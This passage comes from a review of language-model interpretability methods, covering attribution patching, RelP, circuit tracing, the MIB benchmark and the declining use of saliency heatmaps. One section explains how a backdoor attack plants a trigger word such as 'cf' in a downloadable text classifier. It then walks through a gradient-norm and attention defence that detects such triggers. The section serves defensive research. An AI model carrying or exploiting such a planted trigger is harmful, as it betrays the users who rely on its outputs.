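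If the program treats the length as a fixed 10 during the backward pass, the gradient becomes (0, 0.1). The two vectors differ by (−10, 10), so the score is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is exact. This works here because both vectors have the same length. Nanda recommends it for large activations, since the clean and corrupted versions probably have similar lengths but point in different directions.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to more of the model by borrowing rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. They keep the attribution patching formula but replace the gradient with a coefficient from a modified backward pass. One rule holds the scale in layer normalisation constant. Another applies to the neurons' activation function, which in GPT-2 multiplies the input *x* by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on *x*. Their code holds that factor constant.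 At *x* = −0.75 the function outputs −0.17 but its slope is almost exactly zero, so the ordinary gradient would give almost no credit to anything that feeds the neuron. The rule replaces the slope with the factor, about 0.23. The method still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

They tested both methods against activation patching on 100 prompt pairs like the one with John and Mary. The table gives each method's correlation with the true patching effects. The MLP layers are the blocks of neurons between the attention layers.

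| Model | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: AtP | Attention: RelP | MLP: AtP | MLP: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
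| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP was closer to activation patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Plain attribution patching did well on attention outputs in six of the eight models, which fits Nanda's advice to use it on small activations. Its results on MLP outputs ranged from excellent in Gemma to useless in GPT-2 Large. It did poorly in GPT-2 Small partly because the first MLP layer works almost like an extension of the embeddings, so replacing that layer's output is a drastic change.

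The most worrying results are for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the table. RelP has its lowest score in every column on this model, even though it did very well on the half-billion-parameter model from the same family. One model can't establish a trend, but this is a reason to doubt that correlations above 0.9 in small models carry over to the much larger ones that companies deploy. All these figures also come from one task with a fixed sentence pattern.

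Neurons and heads often take part in many unrelated behaviours. Marks, Rager and colleagues therefore built circuits out of features from sparse autoencoders, which are easier to interpret, and estimated each feature's effect with gradients averaged along a path. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated their work on verb agreement, where a model has to prefer "likes" to "like" after the right kind of subject. They judged a circuit by how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is active:

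$$f(C) = \frac{T(C) - T(\emptyset)}{T(M) - T(\emptyset)}$$

Here $T(M)$ is the target for the full model, $T(C)$ is the target with only the circuit active, and $T(\emptyset)$ is the target with every component set to its average. If these are 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5, the circuit keeps 2.0 / 2.5 = 80% of the behaviour. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Circuits found with RelP were about as good as those found using integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took a tenth of the backward passes. However, removing the part of the residual stream that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct badly damaged the model's performance, so the interpretable features don't contain everything the model uses.

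Freezing still more of the model removes the approximation. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. They replace the MLP layers with a trained substitute made of sparse features, add a correction for its errors on that prompt, and hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their original values. Each path from one feature to the next then only multiplies by fixed numbers, so its gradient is constant. If a feature has an activation of 3 and reaches a later one through an attention weight of 0.8 and a fixed weight of 2, it adds exactly 3 × 0.8 × 2 = 4.8 to the later feature's input.

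This is exact only for the frozen model. In the real model, changing the first feature might also change where the heads attend. The graph omits this effect, as CP-LRP does when it scores tokens.

### Comparing the methods on shared tasks

Each of these methods did well in its own creators' tests, which used different tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with fixed prompts, public leaderboards and a private test set. Its four tasks are naming the recipient as in the John and Mary example, adding and subtracting small numbers, answering simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

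For each method they extract circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Everything outside the circuit gets its activation from the corrupted prompt, and they calculate the share of the behaviour that survives, with the same kind of ratio as above. Plotting that share against circuit size gives a curve, from which they take two measures:

- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve. A higher value means the method found the parts that help the model do the task.
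- The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and a constant value of 1. A lower value means the circuit behaves like the whole model, including where the model works against itself.

The measures can conflict. A circuit that leaves out the components opposing the right answer might reach 1.3 times the full model's score. That raises the first measure, but it also adds 0.3 to the distance at that size, because the circuit no longer behaves like the full model.

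Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods were the best at locating circuits, along with methods that learn by optimisation which components to switch off. Attribution methods have an advantage because the benchmark replaces components with their corrupted values, and attribution patching estimates the effect of that replacement. The findings are still much stronger evidence than the results in a method's own paper, because all the methods were tested on the same prompts with the same measures.

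Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons in the benchmark's other half, where the task is to match part of a model to a specific concept. This is compatible with the verb agreement result, where 100 features did more than 1,500 neurons, because a small set of features can preserve a behaviour without any one of them closely matching a concept that a researcher has in mind.

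The benchmark fixes the corrupted prompts because they determine which behavior is being studied. Swapping John and Mary isolates the circuit for choosing between two people in the story, while putting in a random name isolates the circuit for preferring a person in the story to a stranger. Choosing a corrupted prompt is like choosing a baseline in integrated gradients, but its meaning is more concrete. Suitable pairs are hard to write for ordinary text because the two prompts should have the same length and differ in only one detail.

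Zhang and colleagues try to avoid corrupted prompts. They use 100 examples of each task, with five paraphrases of each example, and compute the gradient with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations. They average the gradients over the paraphrases, then apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to each layer's attention heads and MLP weights separately. A head scores high if it accounts for a large share of the directions that recur across the examples and the gradients in its layer consistently point the same way.

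They tested the rankings on twelve tasks, mainly in GPT-2 Small, by patching the top heads and measuring how quickly the difference between the clean and corrupted runs closed. The results were about as good as those of edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients versions, and sometimes better for the first ten heads. On the John and Mary task, all ten of the highest-ranked heads belonged to the 26-head circuit researchers had found by hand. Ten heads chosen at random from the model's 144 would include about two from that circuit. EAP-IG, one of the integrated-gradients versions, did equally well on this task.

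Their comparison also included simpler uses of the same gradients. One, closely related to the gradient-norm score for tokens, ranks each head by the squared L2 norm of the gradient for its weights. This ranking stayed close to random and didn't match the full method on any of the six tasks they show. The length of the gradients was not enough to find the circuit, even though the gradients contained the information needed to find it. Another ranking, based on how consistently each head's gradients pointed the same way, was no better than random on four of the tasks.

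These gradients are taken with respect to weights, so the result doesn't show how well the norm works on activations or tokens. The method also still uses a contrast, since for tasks like this one its target subtracts the logit of a wrong answer from that of the right one. Both models in the study had fewer than 200 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues say that models with billions would need a more efficient version of the calculation.

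## Have saliency methods been abandoned?

Saliency methods have been only partly abandoned. The evidence mostly suggests that researchers no longer accept a heatmap over tokens as an explanation of a model's answer. They still compute the gradient-norm score, although it now has a more modest role. They also still use gradients to measure importance, and now apply them to model components and training data as well as to words.

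### Heatmaps as explanations

Barez and colleagues recommend saliency methods only for triage and first audits. They give input attribution about one page in a main text of nearly 130 and list it among the topics they discuss without covering in depth. They say mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, must deal with the model's internal parts and establish causes by intervening on them, and a token heatmap does neither.

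They also describe questions that need more than a heatmap, such as whether a model has an intention that its answers don't reveal, or whether it lacks a dangerous capability. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A heatmap can't confirm absence either, because it only assigns credit for an answer the model has already given.

Barez and colleagues don't claim that mechanistic methods can replace simpler ones. Mechanistic work takes more compute and researcher time, and most current circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token. Finding the part of a model responsible for a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that changing that part will control the behaviour. Heatmaps are now less trusted as explanations, but no equally fast method has replaced them.

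Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, present saliency maps as an early stage in a history that leads through probes and attention maps to circuits. They write that a map "may reveal sensitivity without explaining mechanism", and their review excludes work that offers only surface-level explanations.

Both are reviews of mechanistic interpretability, written by people who had already decided that explanations at the level of inputs and outputs weren't enough. They are good evidence of what that community thinks, but it is only part of the field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe how it became separate, drawing on Saphra and Wiegreffe's 2024 paper *Mechanistic?*. Mechanistic interpretability began with vision models, and its researchers published much of their early work on blogs and forums. A second community grew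 up in language processing, mostly unaware of the first. When the mechanistic researchers also turned to language models, language-processing researchers accused them of rediscovering existing methods, and the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight.

The split between language-processing and mechanistic interpretability researchers makes it harder to tell whether a method has been abandoned, because it can disappear from one group's papers and continue in the other's under a new name. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of probing, which language-processing researchers used long before mechanistic interpretability existed and which many people now call a mechanistic method. Gradients may have followed a similar route, since attribution patching uses them but its name doesn't mention saliency.

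Publication counts offer a rough check on how large the two fields are. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, a database of academic papers, in spring 2025:

| Search phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
| "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |

Explainable AI, the older and broader field, includes saliency maps. It was still growing quickly in 2024, so mechanistic interpretability had not displaced it. The figure for mechanistic interpretability is certainly too low, because the database doesn't include blog posts and many relevant papers don't use the phrase. The searches were for the names of fields, so they don't show how many papers computed a saliency map. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which most respondents had used feature attribution, is more direct evidence of use, but it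 was small and asked about a whole family of methods.

### Who still uses the gradient norm

The clearest recent example is the backdoor defence by Das and colleagues. In a backdoor attack, the equivalent of a trojan for text, someone trains a model to respond to a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf", and then publishes the model for others to download. The people who download it don't know the trigger. The defence checks each text in four steps:

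1. Add up the attention that each token receives, averaged over every head and layer, and subtract the average for the text.
2. Divide each token's gradient norm by the average for the text.
3. Multiply the two results. The highest product in the text is its anomaly score.
4. If the anomaly score is above a threshold, change one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens and classify the altered text instead.

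These invented numbers show the calculation for "the film cf was great":

| Token | Attention received | Minus the average | Gradient norm | Divided by the average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
| film | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| cf | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.86 | 2.00 |
| was | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.09 |
| great | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

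The trigger stands out on both gradient norm and attention. The combined score multiplies the two and is negative for any token that receives less attention than average, so a large gradient norm alone can't flag a token. In Das and colleagues' tests on news articles, the combined score let through fewer attacks than either score alone, for every model and attack they compared.

The defence often worked well. On film-review sentences with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, one kind of attack succeeded on 2.7% of the poisoned texts, compared with 72.8% under an existing defence that prunes attention heads. Accuracy on clean texts was 90.2%, about one percentage point lower than with the existing defence. The defence did worse against the same attack on ALBERT, another relative of BERT, where 20.1% of attacks succeeded and clean accuracy was 81.5%. On ALBERT, the pruning defence and a method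 that deletes improbable words each did better on both measures.

Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the anomaly scores for clean texts, so the defence will alter roughly one clean text in 20. For ALBERT they used the 65th percentile, so it will alter about a third.

The gradient norm suits this task unusually well. A trigger is a planted token that decides the label, much like the shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues planted in BERT. The defender only has to find the token the output is most sensitive to, without measuring how much each word contributed to the prediction. But the models were classifiers from the BERT family, so the results are weak evidence about decoder-only models. The main experiments also used specific words as triggers, and a trigger made of sentence structure or writing style would probably not concentrate the gradient on one token.

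Other current uses have a similar form, in that the score suggests something and a separate step shows whether the suggestion was any good:

| Use | What the score does | What shows whether it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor defence | Flags tokens that may be triggers | Fewer successful attacks, with similar accuracy on clean texts |
| Prompt debugging, in the tool by Tenney and colleagues | Suggests which part of a prompt affected the response | The response after the developer edits that part |
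| *GRAIL*, with a variant of the norm | Sets how much each token counts in training | The trained model's performance |

In these cases, a wrong score leads to an unnecessary edit or a less effective training run. The harm would be worse if someone like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example relied on the heatmap as the explanation itself. That may be why engineers still use the score while its reputation as an explanation has declined.

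### How courses and software present it

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page from a university course on interpretability, teaches saliency along with reasons to doubt it. Half of the week's material is about validation. The page gives separate recommendations for separate purposes:

| Purpose | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Quick exploration | Saliency or attention rollout |
| Reliable scores | Integrated gradients, or a version whose path stays closer to real words |
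| Confirmation | Ablation, another name for occlusion |
| Publication | Several methods, with a report on how far they agree |

The page calls saliency "unreliable in deep networks" because of saturation, but recommends it for exploration because it is fast. Students apply several methods to their own examples, repeat the calculations on a model with random weights, and then check whether removing the high-scoring tokens changes the output as expected.

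Ablation is a better check than looking at the heatmap, but it isn't the "ground truth" the page calls it. Removing words one at a time misses redundant ones, and the page warns that the shortened inputs are unnatural. It suggests replacing each token with a plausible alternative, which reduces only the second problem.

Students also learn about "remove and retrain", a stricter test by Hooker and colleagues (2019). It deletes the highest-scoring parts of every training example, trains a new model on what remains and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on damaged examples, the damaged examples it is tested on resemble its training data. In the original experiments on images, many popular methods did no better than removing parts at random. However, the test measures how much useful information the deleted parts held, and the original model may not have used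 that information.

The course also introduces Inseq, a Python library by Sarti and colleagues (2023) for models that generate text. The user names a model, a text and a method, and the library returns scores for each generated token. In one exercise, a model translates "The doctor asked the nurse to help" into Italian and has to choose grammatical genders. The scores suggest which English words led to each choice. Saliency is one of about a dozen methods the library offers, alongside gradient×input, integrated gradients, occlusion and attention weights.

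Inseq makes the score easy to obtain, but that doesn't show that people trust it. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, convenience was the most common reason for choosing a method. Software like Inseq can therefore keep a method in use whether or not it is accurate, though it can also make it easier to compare that method with better ones.

### The argument that circuit finding rests on saliency

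Circuit finding is one of the most active parts of interpretability, and its main fast method, attribution patching, uses gradients. Some people might therefore argue that saliency has not declined at all:

1. Saliency scores and attribution patching both come from a first-order expansion, which treats the model as a straight line near one point.
2. Methods that share an expansion share a foundation.
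3. Circuit finding therefore rests on saliency, and saliency has survived.

The claim about the expansion is correct for the basic versions of these methods. Let $z$ be any set of numbers in the model and $\delta$ a change to them. Then

$$T(z + \delta) \approx T(z) + \nabla_z T \cdot \delta$$

Each score comes from this formula with a particular $z$ and a particular $\delta$:

| Score | Numbers that change | Change |
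|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | One token's embedding | The shift of a fixed length that has the largest effect |
| Gradient×input | One token's embedding | Shrinking the embedding to zero |
| Attribution patching | One component's activation | Replacing it with its value on another prompt |
| Gradient dot product | The model's weights | One training step on one example |

The last row comes from data attribution, which aims to identify the training examples that led to a model's behaviour. The method takes the dot product of two gradients with respect to the weights, that of the loss on a test text and that of the loss on a training example. Suppose the test text's gradient is (1, 2) and the training example's is (2, 1), so their dot product is 4. One training step on that example with a learning rate of 0.01 would then lower the loss on the test text by about 0.04. A training example with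 the gradient (−2, 1) has a dot product of 0, so a step on it would leave the test loss unchanged, to a first approximation.

Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied gradient-based data attribution to language models with up to 52 billion parameters (cited in Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is further evidence that gradient attribution has not been abandoned.

Circuit researchers depend on gradients mainly for speed, so it is too strong to say that circuit finding rests on them. Activation patching, which researchers treat as the standard that attribution patching has to match, needs no gradients, and the more accurate fast methods modify the plain gradient. Attribution patching also doesn't seem to descend directly from heatmaps, since Nanda started from activation patching.

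### Does a shared technique make a shared foundation?

Zhang and colleagues make the best case for saying yes. They define three problems, and the goal in each is a function that assigns scores for one output. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, data attribution scores training examples, and component attribution scores the model's internal parts. They sort published methods by technique and find that all three fields use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. They conclude that the three kinds of attribution "differ mainly in perspective".

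Saturation makes the gradient misleading for the same mathematical reason whether it is used to score a word in a review or a key in an attention head. Some repairs developed for inputs now also improve the search for circuits, including integrated gradients and rules developed to produce heatmaps. The table's empty cells suggest other methods that could be transferred. For example, researchers have used second derivatives to score training data and pairs of input features, but the table lists no such method for components.

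Zhang and colleagues also rely on Han and colleagues (2022), who showed that eight feature attribution methods all fit a simple function to the model near one input. These methods include the plain gradient, gradient×input, integrated gradients and occlusion. They differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure the quality of the fit. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that component attribution may have the same structure, with the function fitted over the model's components instead of its inputs, but this has not been proven for the methods that find circuits.

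Even where the unification is proven, good results for one method don't make another trustworthy. The gradient norm and gradient×input are both in Han's framework, yet they gave "eastwood" the highest and lowest scores in the same film-review sentence. Zhang and colleagues say the framework helps explain such disagreements. That is useful, but two methods can belong to the same framework while only one measures what the user wants to know.

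Two methods can share an expansion without being the same kind of method. Developers train neural networks by taking small steps against the gradient of the loss, which relies on the same straight-line approximation as saliency methods, but training is not a saliency method. To share a foundation, two methods need more in common than the formula, such as the question researchers use them to answer and the way researchers check the answers.

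Zhang and colleagues accept that methods of all three kinds compute gradients for "different purposes with different objectives", and that each field has its own motivations and best practices. They describe Saphra and Wiegreffe as holding that different communities give "attribution" different meanings for historical, cultural and methodological reasons. They see this as compatible with their own thesis because it concerns definitions rather than separate techniques. They seem to reconcile the two views too quickly. If two communities disagree about what an attribution score should establish, a shared formula doesn't settle whether a score has established it.

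### What patching adds

Three differences could count against calling circuit finding a form of saliency, though each is smaller than it first appears. Attribution patching specifies a replacement activation, it scores model components instead of words, and researchers can check its scores by intervening on the model.

Attribution patching has a clear advantage over the gradient norm because it specifies a replacement and the gradient norm doesn't. Other saliency methods also specify one, such as the baseline in integrated gradients, so this advantage doesn't separate all component scores from all token scores.

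A heatmap over tokens can seem right to readers because they know what the words mean. A score for a model component doesn't persuade people in this way, because few of them have any expectation about, for example, the eighth head in the tenth layer of GPT-2. But when the components are features with readable labels, such as "sport" or "politeness", a graph of them can be as persuasive and as misleading as a heatmap.

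The border between the two kinds of target is also not always clear. Barez and colleagues say attribution methods "begin to overlap" with mechanistic ones when researchers apply them inside the model. They cite edge attribution patching, the method by Syed and colleagues, as an example, and also list it among mainstream methods for finding circuits. The course page combines the two in an exercise on puns, which scores words by their effect on a target inside the model. Students find which words raise the "pun" score of a small classifier that reads the model's activations.

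Checking by intervention is the most important of the three, but it is something researchers do after computing a score. The formula itself contains no intervention. Under the requirements set by Barez and colleagues, the combinations come out as follows:

| Analysis | Studies internal parts | Intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Token heatmap alone | No | No |
| Token heatmap, then removal of the top words | No | Yes, on the input |
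| Attribution patching alone | Yes | No, it only estimates the result of an intervention |
| Attribution patching, then real patches on the top components | Yes | Yes |

An unchecked list of attention heads from attribution patching is therefore like an unchecked heatmap. It shows where to look, but it may be wrong. Barez and colleagues say that removing the input words a method highlights can test a causal claim about those words. Even a successful check has limits, and Edin and colleagues argue that patching one component at a time misses information that a model holds in two places.

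Attribution patching is easier to check than the gradient norm because its score estimates the same quantity that the checking experiment measures. Researchers can plot estimated effects against real ones to see how accurate the method is, which is how Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that it was excellent for some components and useless for others. The gradient norm has no comparable test. Shifting the embedding slightly would confirm the norm but reveal nothing about the word, and removing or replacing the word tests a different and much larger change. When a removal test contradicts the norm, it is unclear whether the score was inaccurate or measured something else.

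The success of attribution patching shows that gradients remain useful, but it doesn't make the gradient norm a better explanation of which words mattered. A token heatmap can still suggest which word to change in the kind of experiment circuit researchers run. If the map for "Can you stop the dog from" highlights "dog", someone can replace "dog" with "baby" and run the model again. If "crying" then becomes more likely than "barking", that is evidence of how the word affected the prediction.
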